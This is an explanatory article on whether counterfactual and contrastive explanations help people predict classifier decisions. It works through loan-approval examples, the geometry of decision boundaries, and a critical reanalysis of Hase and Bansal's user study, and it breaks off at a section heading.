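# Counterfactual and contrastive explanations as aids to predicting classifier behavior

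## What people are shown and what they are asked to predict

A counterfactual explanation accounts for a single decision of a machine-learning system by showing a version of the input, usually changed as little as possible, that receives a different output. If a bank's software turns down a loan, the applicant might learn that she would have got it with a slightly higher income. Computer scientists have published more than a hundred methods for generating these explanations, and some legal scholars favor them because a company can provide one without disclosing how its software works. Supporters also claim that people find counterfactuals natural and easy to grasp. If so, people who have read some counterfactual explanations of a system should be better at predicting what it will do with other inputs. Researchers have tested this in experiments since 2009, mostly with small or simulated systems.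 The results are hard to compare without knowing what the participants saw and what they had to predict.

### One refused loan

Suppose a loan applicant has an income of 40 and a debt of 15, both in thousands. The lender uses a *classifier*, a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, here "approve" and "refuse". This one subtracts debt from income and approves if the result is at least 30. The applicant scores 25, so the output is "refuse". Real classifiers use more features and rarely follow such a simple rule, and the applicant would not know the rule. The *decision boundary* is the set of inputs at which the prediction switches from one class to another, here the line where income exceeds debt by exactly 30.

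If the applicant asks why the loan was refused, a counterfactual explanation would be: "With an income of 45 instead of 40, you would have got the loan." This is one form of *contrastive explanation*, which is any explanation of why the model gave one output rather than a named alternative. "Refuse rather than approve, because your debt is too high for your income" is also contrastive, though it gives no alternative value for income or debt. Some experiments compare counterfactuals with a *causal explanation*, which names only the feature behind the decision: "The lender refused because your income is 40."

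The main alternative to a counterfactual is the *feature-importance explanation*, a list of the input features with a score for how much each contributed to the prediction. An average applicant, with an income of 50 and a debt of 10, would score 40. Our applicant scores 15 less, and the list scores her income at −10 and her debt at −5 to account for the difference. SHAP, a widely used program, produces scores that add up in this way. LIME, the other common one, samples inputs close to the applicant's, records the classifier's outputs and fits a simple linear formula to them. Both programs give the applicant a ranking of her features instead of a counterfactual's single example of somebody the lender would approve.

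### How a program finds a counterfactual

The standard recipe comes from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. Write *x* for the original input, *x′* for the changed version, *f* for the model's output and *y′* for the output one would like to see. The program searches for the *x′* that solves

$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda} \; \lambda\,(f(x') - y')^2 + d(x, x')$$

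The first term is the squared difference between the model's output on the changed input, *x′*, and the target output. The second term, *d*, is the distance between *x′* and the original input, so it penalizes large changes. λ sets the weight of the first term relative to the second. In practice, the program solves for *x′*, then raises λ and solves again until the output is close enough to the target.

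For *d*, Wachter and colleagues suggest adding up the absolute change in each feature after dividing it by that feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of how much the feature typically varies in the data. Say this is 10 for income and 2.5 for debt. Raising income by 5 then costs 0.5, while cutting debt by 5 costs 2, so the search leaves debt alone. With a target score of 30 and λ at 0.01, the best solution is to change nothing at all. At 0.1 the answer is an income of 44.5, and at 1 it is 44.95. The search creeps towards 45 without quite arriving, which is why λ has to keep rising. (Some later papers put λ on the distance term instead, among them Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*. The trade-off is the same, but a large λ then pulls the answer back towards the original input.)

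A counterfactual depends heavily on the distance measure, which sets what the designer counts as a small change, as well as on the classifier's behavior. Wachter and colleagues tried several distance measures on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and entrance-exam score. With plain squared distance, the search tended to change the grade average, which has a narrow range, and it gave race fractional and negative values. When they restricted race to 0 or 1, one student's counterfactual required a grade average of −1.6. With the weighted distance, the counterfactuals for all five students in their example kept the grade average the same and changed the exam score, in two cases along with race.

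This recipe gives two computed measures of a counterfactual. *Proximity* is its distance from the original input, and *sparsity* is the number of features that differ. The income-of-45 explanation changes one feature, so its sparsity is one. Designers generally prefer low values of both because they assume people find small, simple changes easier to understand.

Wachter and colleagues intended counterfactuals to help people affected by a decision understand the reasons for it, contest it, or get a better result next time. They wrote that counterfactuals do not attempt to convey the logic of the system. Asking whether people can go on to predict *other* decisions therefore holds counterfactuals to a harder standard than their inventors set.

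### Two prediction tasks

*Simulatability* is how well a person can predict a model's outputs. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, proposed two ways to test it. In *forward simulation*, a person gets an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In *counterfactual simulation*, the person gets an input, the model's output and an explanation, and works out what must change for the model to give a desired output. For the lender, a forward question would be whether someone with an income of 60 and a debt of 35 gets a loan. A counterfactual question would be what our refused applicant needs to change to get one.

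Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, altered the second task so that the experimenter edits the input, say by cutting the applicant's debt to 8, and the participant predicts the new output. They found this easier to run at scale than collecting people's own edits. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) defines the task the same way, while *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) keeps the original meaning, so it is worth checking what participants did in each study. The difference may affect scores, since Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, cite earlier work in which people were less accurate at producing a change themselves than at predicting an outcome from the features.

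The names also make it easy to confuse the task with the aid. Counterfactual simulation is a task participants perform, with or without counterfactual explanations to help them. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), people read a language model's explanation of its answer to one question and then judged what it would answer to an altered question. This was counterfactual simulation, but the explanations were ordinary reasoning rather than counterfactual explanations. Warren and colleagues' participants did read counterfactual explanations, about drink-driving limits, but then predicted outcomes for a new set of people instead of doing counterfactual simulation. Only experiments in which participants saw counterfactual explanations bear directly on whether those explanations help.

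### What a fair test needs

The quantity of interest, the *explanation effect*, is prediction accuracy with explanations minus accuracy without them, in percentage points. Hase and Bansal listed four design choices needed for a trustworthy estimate and said no earlier study had combined them.

A study needs a comparison in which people see no explanations. People can learn a lot about a lender by looking at sixteen applicants and the decisions they got, so a high score after reading explanations is weak evidence on its own that the explanations helped. The comparison can be a separate group or an earlier phase with the same people. Testing the same people twice takes fewer participants, but practice may raise the second score.

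The test cases must differ from the explained ones because many explanations contain the answer. LIME's output includes a predicted probability, and "you would have got the loan" implies a refusal. Hase and Bansal found three earlier studies that used the same items for explanation and testing. Counterfactual simulation has a subtler version of this problem. When the edited input happens to match the counterfactual explanation, the participant only has to read the answer from the explanation.

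The test also has to include enough cases the model gets wrong. Otherwise participants can do well by ignoring the model and giving the true answer. In Hase and Bansal's study, a classifier that predicted people's incomes was right about 83% of the time. Someone who knew every true answer but nothing about the model would score about 83% on a random sample of cases. If the model were right on half the test cases and wrong on the other half, that person would score 50%.

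Finally, participants must answer every item. If they can skip items, an explanation that applies to very few cases looks excellent, because people answer only where it applies. Warren and colleagues provided a "Don't know" button, which creates a related problem if that answer counts as wrong. An explanation that only makes people more willing to guess will then raise accuracy, because a blind guess between two options is right half the time.

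What a good score means also depends on whether people can still see the explanations while they make predictions. If they can, the score measures how useful the explanations are as a reference. In a *transfer test*, the experimenter removes the explanations and presents new cases, so the score measures what people have learned.

### Three things that go by the name of understanding

Researchers have used "understanding" to refer to three separate outcomes: predicting the model, predicting the truth, and feeling that one understands. In the loan example, predicting the model means knowing that the lender will refuse, predicting the truth means knowing whether the applicant would repay, and feeling that one understands means the applicant reports that the decision makes sense to her.

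Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, measured the first two side by side. In the first of four experiments, they divided 1,250 people among several presentations of a model of New York apartment prices and a group with no model. Those with a model guessed what it would predict for each apartment, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. People who could see the workings of a model with only two features were the best at guessing its predictions. But this did not lead them to follow those predictions more closely, though the model was more accurate than they were. People who could see a model's workings were also *worse* at correcting its large errors on two unusual apartments. That gap essentially disappeared in a later experiment when a note pointed out what was unusual, so information overload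 is a likely cause.

In many experiments on counterfactuals, predicting the system's output is the same as predicting the correct answer. The "AI" in Warren and colleagues' study was a standard formula for blood alcohol, and its output was correct by definition. Participants who already knew something about drinking could score well without learning anything from the system, and the researchers could not balance right and wrong predictions because the system made no wrong ones.

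Self-reports are a poor substitute for testing either kind of prediction. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020), 183 people predicted a simulated AI's judgments about the fat content of meals, and others made those judgments with the AI's help. The people predicting the AI preferred explanations that showed similar meals. Those making their own judgments preferred lists of ingredients, but they caught more of the AI's errors when shown similar meals. Hase and Bansal likewise found no evidence that people's ratings of an explanation predicted whether they then answered correctly, although their estimates were too imprecise to rule out a link.

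Ratings are still common. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) asked 167 people to rate 85 counterfactuals on five questions, including whether each was understandable and whether it was satisfying, but not to predict anything. The ratings correlated only weakly with computed measures such as proximity and sparsity, which is a problem for designers who rely on those measures, though with 25 to 30 explanations per dataset, the study could reliably detect only large correlations. A single factor also accounted for 74% of the variation in the five ratings, so rating an explanation "understandable" may mean little more than liking it.

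### How many methods had been tested on people

*If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations* (Keane, Kenny and colleagues, 2021), a survey of 100 counterfactual methods, is the usual source for the share of methods tested on users, but later authors have quoted its figure in several incompatible ways. The abstract gives the share as 21%. According to the body of the paper, 36 of 117 papers (31%) included a user study of some kind, 25 of the 100 papers that introduced a method tested it on people, and 7 of the 100 compared methods with each other. Since 25 is 21% of 117, the abstract's percentage is probably based on all 117 papers rather than the 100 methods.

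Warren and colleagues put the share of papers with any user testing too low, at 21% of 117. Delaney and colleagues correctly put it at 31% but give the total as 127 papers. *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) gives 21% of 100 studies, and *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) gives 21% with no total. The safest reading is that by early 2021 designers had tested about a quarter of their methods on people, and 7% of methods had been compared with a rival method. Many of the tests compared counterfactuals with no explanation, so they could not show whether one method was better than another.

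More and better user studies of counterfactuals had begun to appear by 2023, according to *Explaining Groups of Instances Counterfactually for XAI* (2023). Across explainable AI as a whole, however, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found human tests in only 128 of 18,254 papers, or 0.7%. Their keyword search of titles and abstracts will have missed studies that used other words, but they calculate that even a tenfold undercount would leave the share at 7%. Many of the 128 papers asked participants little more than whether the explanation seemed explainable.

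## What one counterfactual can and cannot reveal about a decision boundary

Few researchers have tested whether counterfactuals help people, so the belief that they do rests largely on philosophy and psychology. Both fields give reasons to think a person can learn something from a counterfactual, but simple geometry also limits how much, even for a reader who forgets nothing and makes no mistakes.

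### Why a contrast might help

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) draws on more than 250 social science publications about explanation. One of its main conclusions is that people who ask why something happened want to know why it happened *instead of something else*. Miller calls the event that happened the fact and the alternative the foil. Someone who asks why Elizabeth opened the door might be wondering why she didn't leave it closed, or why she didn't turn on the air conditioning. "Because she was hot" answers the first question but not the second, since being hot is a reason to do either. When a loan applicant asks why they were refused, the foil has to be approval, because the lender has only two possible outputs.

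A contrast also leaves less to explain. Miller's example is a program that identifies arthropods in pictures. To explain why it labeled a picture "beetle" rather than "spider", it is enough to say that the animal has six legs, without mentioning its eyes or wings. But flies have six legs too, so someone who had learned only this explanation could not tell which six-legged animals the program calls beetles. The explanation is short because it omits whatever doesn't separate the fact from the foil, and some of what it omits matters for other predictions.

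Miller also reports the psychologist Fritz Heider's view that people want explanations so that they can build a stable model of someone or something and use it for prediction and control. If so, people should tend to treat a counterfactual as a clue to the general rule. But Van Bouwel and Weber, whom Miller cites, think that some why-questions have no foil, because people sometimes ask out of curiosity about how a fact fits into the world, with no alternative in mind. A person trying to predict a lender's future decisions may want something closer to an explanation of how a decision fits with the rest of the lender's behavior.

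The psychological argument is that a counterfactual leads people to imagine two possibilities, and comparing them can point to a cause. For example, someone who thinks "if kangaroos had no tails, they would topple over" pictures a real kangaroo standing up and an imaginary one falling over (*Counterfactual Thinking*, Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science). In *Imaginative Thought*, Byrne (2026) describes a student who thinks she would have passed an exam if she had spent less time with her friends. She has identified a possible cause of failing and can plan the next semester accordingly. Warren and colleagues predicted that counterfactuals would help people more than causal explanations, partly because readers would have two possibilities to compare.

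Some people may not make the comparison. Orenes, García-Madruga and colleagues (2019), in *The Comprehension of Counterfactual Conditionals*, tracked people's eye movements as they listened to sentences such as "if there had been oranges then there would have been pears". Some people looked at both a picture of the two fruits and a picture without them, while others looked only at the picture with the fruits.

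The comparison also takes effort. Byrne, writing about children, says it requires enough working memory to hold both possibilities, and the ability to suppress one while thinking about the other and to switch between them. Warren and colleagues cite a finding that people reflecting on an imagined bad event produce twice as many causal explanations as counterfactual thoughts. They also cite evidence that people who imagine how an accident could have been avoided don't spontaneously change continuous quantities such as speed or time. Income and debt are also continuous, so the loan counterfactual may be one of the harder ones. In an earlier survey, *Counterfactuals in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), Byrne cautioned that some counterfactuals help people more than others and suggested that designers learn from the ones people come up with themselves.

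### Help with one decision

Information about a single decision is enough for the purposes Wachter and colleagues had in mind. An applicant whose counterfactual involves income can check whether the lender recorded her income correctly and judge whether a pay rise would make it worth applying again, without knowing how the lender treats anyone else.

Wachter and colleagues called counterfactuals "a minimal form of explanation" and wrote that they may be insufficient where it is important to understand how a system functions. They also saw an advantage in disclosing so little, arguing that a company that has to provide only a limited number of counterfactuals is less likely to reveal trade secrets or help people game its system. But a person who could predict every decision would know most of what the company wants to keep secret, so an explanation that protects the secret well should be a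 poor way to teach the decision boundary.

### One point on the boundary

Take a second lender, whose classifier weighs debt more heavily than the earlier one did. It computes

$$\text{score} = 0.05 \times \text{income} - 0.10 \times \text{debt} - 1$$

and approves if the score is at least 0. The same applicant, with an income of 40 and a debt of 15, scores 2 − 1.5 − 1 = −0.5, so the lender refuses her. The decision boundary is the line where the score is exactly 0, which works out as income = 20 + 2 × debt.

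She could get the loan by raising her income to 50, by cutting her debt to 10, or by doing a little of both to reach an income of 42 and a debt of 11. All three are correct counterfactuals, and each is the nearest under some measure of distance. By straight-line distance, the combined change is nearest at about 4.5, compared with 5 for the debt change and 10 for the income change. If the program adds up the unweighted changes in each feature, the debt change is nearest, with a total of 5. With the weighting from the earlier example, where a typical variation is 10 for income and 2.5 for debt, the income change is nearest, with a distance of 1.

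Suppose the applicant reads only "With an income of 50 instead of 40, you would have got the loan", and suppose 50 is the lowest income that would have been enough. She now knows one point on the boundary, (50, 15), but not the boundary's slope, which is how much extra income makes up for each extra unit of debt. So she can't predict the decision for a friend with an income of 46 and a debt of 12.

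The applicant can't tell from the explanation whether her friend will be approved. The friend earns less than 50 but owes less than 15. A lender that ignored debt and required an income of 50 would refuse the friend, and a lender that required income to exceed debt by 35 would too, since the friend falls short by 1. Both rules fit the explanation, but the actual lender approves the friend, who scores 2.3 − 1.2 − 1 = 0.1. A straight boundary through (50, 15) puts the friend on the approval side only if a unit of debt counts for at least 1⅓ units of income, and the applicant has no way to find out whether it does.

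If she assumes that extra income never hurts and extra debt never helps, she can still be sure that the lender approves anyone with an income of at least 50 and a debt of at most 15, and refuses anyone with an income below 50 and a debt of 15 or more. Without the explanation, she could have been sure only that the lender refuses people who earn 40 or less and owe 15 or more. She can't predict the decision for anyone who is better off than (50, 15) on one feature and worse off on the other.

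She might mistake "income of 50" for a general rule. A *sufficient* condition guarantees a result, while a *necessary* condition is required for it. An income of at least 50 is both necessary and sufficient for approval as long as her debt stays at 15, but it is neither for applicants in general. The lender refuses someone with an income of 50 and a debt of 20, who scores −0.5, and approves the friend who earns 46. If her own debt rose by even one unit, an income of 50 would no longer get her approved. This counts against the counterfactual by a standard Miller calls robustness, under which people value a cause more if it would still have its effect in somewhat different conditions.

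According to Warren and colleagues, people who make up counterfactuals tend to undo causes that were necessary for the outcome, whereas the causes they give when explaining it may be only sufficient. A counterfactual can therefore be a good guide to what this refusal depended on. But changing either the applicant's income or her debt would have prevented the refusal, and a reader who sees only the income counterfactual may not realize that debt mattered too.

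### More points, or the weights

A second counterfactual solves the problem if the reader knows that the boundary is straight. "With a debt of 10 instead of 15, you would have got the loan" adds the boundary point (40, 10). Between the two points, 5 less debt makes up for 10 less income, so each unit of debt counts for 2 units of income. The friend owes 12, which is 3 less than 15, so she needs an income of 44, which is 6 less than 50. She earns 46, so she would get the loan.

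The same reasoning extends to classifiers with more features. A flat boundary with *d* features satisfies

$$w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_dx_d + b = 0$$

where the *w*s are the feature weights and *b* is a constant, the intercept. That makes *d* + 1 unknown numbers, but doubling all of them leaves the boundary where it was, so only *d* of them are really free. Each point on the boundary supplies one equation. It therefore takes *d* points to fix the boundary, and they must be in general position, meaning that none of them is redundant. With three features, for example, the three points must not lie on one line. One way to get suitable points is to change each feature of the same applicant in turn, provided that every feature can flip the decision on its own.

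A real counterfactual usually reveals far too little to reconstruct a decision boundary. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict diabetes risk from eight features, and the explanation for one woman changed only her insulin level. Even if the network's boundary had been flat, a reader would have needed seven more boundary points to reconstruct it.

A single counterfactual can, however, fix the entire boundary if the boundary is straight and the counterfactual is the nearest point on it by straight-line distance. The shortest path to a straight line meets it at a right angle, so the direction of the change reveals the slope. From (40, 15) to (42, 11), income rises by 2 and debt falls by 4, which means that debt has twice the weight of income. But the reader has to know that both conditions hold, and she has to know some geometry. The nearest point also depends on the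 units, and would change if income were measured in single dollars instead of thousands. Most people would probably see "an income of 42 and a debt of 11" as just another example of a successful applicant.

Feature weights, by contrast, show the boundary's slope but not its position. Someone who knows that the weights are 0.05 for income and −0.10 for debt can work out that 1 unit of debt offsets 2 units of income. She can also tell that the friend is a better prospect than the original applicant, with a weighted total of 1.1 compared with 0.5. But she can't tell whether 1.1 is enough unless she also knows the intercept of −1. The income counterfactual would give her the threshold, because an income of 50 and a debt of 15 give a weighted total of exactly 1. The weights and a single counterfactual together therefore determine the whole boundary.

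The feature-importance scores people see in practice are often not weights. Relative to an average applicant with an income of 50 and a debt of 10, our applicant's income and debt each get a SHAP score of −0.5. A unit of debt counts for twice as much as a unit of income, but a reader might conclude from the equal scores that the two features matter equally. She can recover the weights by dividing each score by the applicant's difference from the average for that feature, but only if she knows the averages.

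### Curves, interactions and odd corners

All of this assumes a straight boundary, which many classifiers don't have. Suppose the boundary bows outward between the two known points, so that someone with a debt of 12 needs an income of 47. Both counterfactuals remain correct, but the lender now refuses the friend. If the boundary doubles back, an applicant could be approved with an income of 50 but refused with an income of 60. An interval counterfactual, which gives a range of approved incomes, would at least settle whether that happens for this applicant.

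Features can also interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on another. Our lender might use the formula above for renters but reduce the weight on debt from −0.10 to −0.02 for homeowners. A renter who has seen both counterfactuals can work out the renters' boundary exactly. She would then expect the lender to refuse a homeowner with an income of 30 and a debt of 20, because a renter with those figures would score −1.5. But the homeowner scores 0.1 and gets the loan. Counterfactuals that change only income or only debt do not show that home ownership matters.

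Curved boundaries also cause trouble for feature weights, and here counterfactuals have an advantage. In an appendix, Wachter and colleagues fitted straight lines to a curve around the same input, over ranges of different widths, and used them to find an input that would score −10. The line that matched the curve at the starting point gave an input of −2.5, where the actual score was 91.5. Other lines implied that no score except 0 was possible. The counterfactual was an input of 2.15, which was correct because the search checks the score on the real curve. They did not claim that this made counterfactuals better in general, and added that a counterfactual would not help someone who wanted to know the local slope.

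A counterfactual can also be correct and still mislead. Suppose the lender's training data contain nobody with an income of 40 and a debt of 16, and because of a quirk in training, the classifier approves people in a small region around that point. "With a debt of 16 instead of 15, you would have got the loan" would be true, but it would tell a reader next to nothing about the rest of the classifier. It would also suggest that borrowing more helps, which is false almost everywhere else. Researchers call such a counterfactual *unjustified*, because it cannot be connected to any real example of an approved applicant without crossing the decision boundary.

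Delaney and colleagues report, citing Laugel and colleagues, that in some domains 30% of the explanations produced by methods that search for small changes could lie outside the distribution of the data. Even a realistic counterfactual tends to be a borderline member of its new class, because the search stops just over the boundary. When Delaney and colleagues asked people to make their own counterfactuals for misclassified images, the participants made larger changes, which brought the images closer to typical members of the other class.

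For the lender, a more typical approved applicant might have an income of 70 and a debt of 5. Seeing this applicant would show more about who usually gets a loan but less about where the boundary is. Typical examples should be enough to predict the lender's decisions when most of the test cases are clear-cut, but borderline examples should be more useful when the test cases are close calls.

### What experiments should find

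Accuracy should rise most on cases close to the explained ones, especially those that differ only in the feature the counterfactual changed. After reading "income of 50", people should do well on applicants with a debt of 15 and incomes of 48 or 53, and worse on the friend with an income of 46 and a debt of 12. An experimenter who tests only the easier kind of case will overestimate how much of the boundary people have learned.

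Gains should also be weak on a transfer test. The most informative test cases are trade-offs, where an applicant is better on one feature and worse on another. If people do well on cases that resemble the explained ones but no better than a control group on trade-offs, they have probably remembered examples rather than worked out a boundary.

Several counterfactuals, or ranges of values, should help more than a single point, but people may not make full use of them. A participant who reads one counterfactual for each of sixteen applicants has seen up to sixteen points on the boundary, far more than she needs to determine a straight-line boundary over two features. If she still can't predict new cases, she has enough information but has trouble remembering or combining it. Several counterfactuals for the same applicant may be easier to combine because they share a starting point.

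A counterfactual should have only a narrow advantage over a causal explanation. "The lender refused because your income is 40" already shows that income matters, and the counterfactual adds that an income of 50 would have been enough. It should therefore improve predictions mainly when they depend on where the threshold is. Feature weights should help more with trade-offs between features. People who see both weights and a counterfactual should do better than people who see either alone, if they can do the arithmetic.

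## Before-and-after tests of a decision-boundary explanation

In 2020, Hase and Bansal ran an experiment that can check some of these expectations. They tested five kinds of explanation, including the *decision-boundary explanation*, which changes an input step by step until it crosses the boundary and gives the model's score at each step. They measured how well people predicted two classifiers before and after seeing explanations, in both forward and counterfactual simulation. Decision-boundary explanations barely changed people's accuracy, but very few people saw them, so the experiment can't rule out a sizeable benefit or harm.

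### From face images to sentences and tables

The idea of a path across the boundary came from research on image classifiers. A well-chosen change to an image's pixels can flip a prediction while being invisible to a person, which makes it useless as an explanation. Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues (2018), in *xGEMs*, avoided this by searching only among realistic images. They trained a generative model, a network *G* that turns a short list of numbers *z*, called a latent code, into an image. Their program then looks for the code that solves

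$$\min_{z} \; \mathcal{L}(x, G(z)) + \lambda\,\ell(f(G(z)), y')$$

The first term penalizes images that differ from the original, *x*, and the second penalizes images that the classifier *f* does not assign to the target class *y′*. Wachter and colleagues use the same two terms, but here the program changes the latent code instead of the input. It starts with the original image's code and changes it in small steps until the label switches.

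Joshi and colleagues meant this as a diagnostic tool for data scientists, and they demonstrated it on two classifiers of hair color. They trained one on faces of both sexes and the other on a skewed set in which everyone with black hair was male and everyone with blond hair was female. When the program altered faces until the hair-color label switched, the apparent gender also switched in 43% of cases for the skewed classifier and 17% for the other. Someone who saw enough of these images could tell that the skewed classifier was relying on gender. ExplainGAN, published by Samangouei and colleagues the same year, also uses generated images to cross a decision boundary.

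Hase and Bansal knew of no equivalent for classifiers of text or tables, so they wrote a simpler program that needs no generative model. It works as follows:

1. The program makes 10,000 randomly edited copies of the input.
2. It runs the classifier on every copy and keeps those that get the opposite prediction.
3. From these it chooses the copy with the fewest edits.
4. It puts the edits in order. At each step it tries all the remaining edits and makes the one that least changes the *evidence margin*, which is the score for the positive class minus the score for the negative class.
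5. It shows the reader the original input, the steps and the margin at each step. If there are more than four steps, it shows only the last four.

Many copies will tie for the fewest edits, so the full distance measure has a second term:

$$d(x, x') = \sum_j \mathbb{1}(x_j \neq x'_j) + \lVert h(x) - h(x') \rVert_2^2$$

The sum counts the features that differ, so in the loan example, raising income by 5 and raising it by 500 would both count as one edit. The other term is the squared distance between *h*(*x*) and *h*(*x′*), the network's internal representations of the two inputs. This term is scaled to be so small that the program puts sparsity first and uses a kind of proximity only to choose among equally sparse candidates.

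The second lender's score was 0.05 × income − 0.10 × debt − 1, and the applicant had an income of 40 and a debt of 15. If no copy with a single edit got the loan, the program might choose one with an income of 45 and a debt of 12. The income edit alone would raise the score to −0.25, and the debt edit alone would raise it to −0.2, so income goes first. The applicant would read that her score is −0.5, that it would be −0.25 with an income of 45, and that it would be 0.05, enough for approval, if her debt were also 12.

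She can learn far more from this than from "With an income of 50 instead of 40, you would have got the loan." Since 5 units of income added 0.25 and 3 units less debt added 0.30, she can work out both weights. She can then use the final score to locate the boundary and, if she knows it is straight, reconstruct all of it. Neural networks have no fixed weight for each feature, and the effect of one edit may depend on the edits before it. Even so, a decision-boundary explanation provides both information about slope and a point close to the boundary, so it is a more promising teaching aid than most counterfactuals.

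The simpler program's edits are less realistic than a generative model's. Hase and Bansal edited sentences by replacing words with near neighbors in GloVe, a standard table of word vectors, which sometimes produced phrases such as "simple in link". They acknowledge that some of this wording would never appear in a real review. Their experiment therefore can't show how people would have done with smoother edits like those of Joshi and colleagues.

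### The same people, tested twice

Hase and Bansal recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics, since the explanations involved probabilities and other quantitative ideas. They excluded two for low scores on a screening test and one for finishing extremely fast. That left 29 people, the number they give in their talk slides. Ten of them took a second test with a new dataset and a new kind of explanation, which brought the total to 39 tests and 2,166 answers.

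One classifier labeled single-sentence excerpts from movie reviews as positive or negative and was right about 81% of the time. The other used records from the Adult dataset to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Both were small neural networks; the income model had two hidden layers of 50 units each. Each test used one dataset, one kind of explanation, and both prediction tasks.

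In the forward task, participants first studied 16 examples with the true labels and the model's predictions. They then predicted the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs without looking back at the examples. Next they studied the same 16 examples with explanations and repeated their predictions for the same new inputs, which tested whether they could apply what they learned from the explanations to inputs outside the 16 examples.

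In the counterfactual task, participants saw the true label of each original input and the model's prediction for it. In the second round they also saw an explanation of that prediction, and could refer to it while answering. Hase and Bansal made the test edits at random, without regard to the explanations. An edited income record, for example, differed from the original in one to three randomly chosen features.

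Random guessing would have scored 50% on either task, because the forward items contained equal numbers of correct positive, wrong positive, correct negative and wrong negative predictions, and half of the edited inputs kept their original prediction. Warren and colleagues criticize many studies of counterfactuals for lacking a control or using too few test items or participants. Hase and Bansal had a control in the first round and many test items, but not many participants.

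They attribute any improvement in the second round to the explanations alone, which is too strong a claim for the forward task. By then, participants had studied the 16 examples twice and were answering the same questions for the second time. In both tasks, practice could have raised their scores and fatigue could have lowered them. No group went through both rounds without explanations, so the study could not measure these effects.

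### Small changes and wide margins

Besides LIME and the decision-boundary explanations, participants saw three kinds of explanation. An *Anchor* explanation is a rule listing features that, if left unchanged, will almost always keep the prediction the same. A *Prototype* explanation shows a similar known case, with scores for the features that make the two cases alike. *Composite* explanations combined the other four kinds, but included only the last step of the decision-boundary path, with the changes that flip the prediction.

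The table gives Hase and Bansal's estimates of the explanation effect in percentage points, with 95% margins. They grouped the same answers once by dataset and once by task, so the "text" column covers both tasks and the "forward" column covers both datasets.

| | Text | Tabular | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before explanations | 62.67% | 70.74% | 69.71% | 63.13% |
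| Decision boundary | −1.93 ± 13.25 | +5.27 ± 10.08 | −0.92 ± 11.87 | +2.48 ± 11.62 |
| LIME | +0.99 ± 9.58 | +11.25 ± 8.83 | +5.70 ± 9.05 | +5.25 ± 10.59 |
| Anchor | +1.71 ± 9.43 | +5.01 ± 8.58 | +0.86 ± 10.48 | +5.66 ± 7.91 |
| Prototype | +3.68 ± 9.67 | +1.68 ± 10.07 | −2.64 ± 9.59 | +9.53 ± 8.55 |
| Composite | +3.80 ± 11.09 | +0.33 ± 10.30 | −2.07 ± 8.51 | +7.36 ± 9.38 |

All four decision-boundary estimates are small relative to their margins of error. The true effect could plausibly range from a 5-point loss to a 15-point gain on tabular data, and from a 15-point loss to an 11-point gain on text. The results are evidence against very large benefits, such as a 20-point improvement in forward simulation, but every column is consistent with a 10-point improvement.

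The margins are this wide because few people saw each kind of explanation. People who saw decision-boundary explanations gave 412 answers, which is seven or eight tests across both datasets at the average of about 56 answers per test. By a standard calculation, an effect would have had to be about 14 to 19 points for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The margins may even be too narrow, because Hase and Bansal computed them by repeatedly resampling people and items, which tends to understate uncertainty when there are few people.

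LIME on tabular data had the largest effect, at 11.25 points (*p* = .014). This was only about 6 points more than the effect of decision-boundary explanations on tabular data, and the margin of error on that difference is about 13 points if the two estimates are treated as independent. Decision-boundary explanations could therefore be as good as LIME or better, so the results don't show that feature-importance scores teach people more. Prototype explanations had an effect of 9.53 points in counterfactual simulation (*p* = .032), 7 points more than decision-boundary explanations, but the margin on that difference is about 14 points, so this comparison is also inconclusive.

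The Prototype comparison has another problem. A prototype model is itself a classifier, which makes its predictions by finding the most similar stored case, so people who saw Prototype explanations were apparently predicting a different network from everyone else. They may have done better because that network was easier to predict.

Both significant results could also be partly luck. Of the 20 estimates in the table, two reached *p* < .05. Twenty independent comparisons of useless explanations would produce two or more such results about a quarter of the time. These 20 comparisons overlap, so that figure is only a rough guide, but a strict correction for 20 comparisons would require *p* < .0025. Even a correction for just the five kinds of explanation on tabular data would require *p* < .01, which LIME's result does not meet. Hase and Bansal made no such correction, as Hase and Shen note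 in their survey of 70 papers on interpretability. In a small experiment, estimates that reach significance also tend to be too high, because only large estimates can reach it.

The Composite results give more reason to doubt LIME's 11-point gain. On tabular data, people who saw LIME's scores alongside three other explanations improved by only 0.33 points. The extra material may have got in the way, since Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected information overload in their own experiments, or LIME's 11-point gain may have been partly chance. The geometry of a straight boundary suggests that weights and a counterfactual should work better together than apart. Composite explanations come closest to testing this here, but they also contained rules and prototypes, so their results don't isolate the effect of that combination.

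Hase and Bansal report that some participants found it hard to remember what they had learned from the 16 examples during the forward task. Consistent with this, accuracy averaged over the five kinds of explanation rose by about 6 points in counterfactual simulation, where people could look at the explanations, and by almost nothing in forward simulation. But some of the 6-point gain may come from practice, and the two tasks differ in more than how much they rely on memory. For decision-boundary explanations alone, the gap between the tasks is 3.4 points with a margin of error of about 17 points, so it is no evidence that people could use the explanations but not remember them.

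### The bittersweet film

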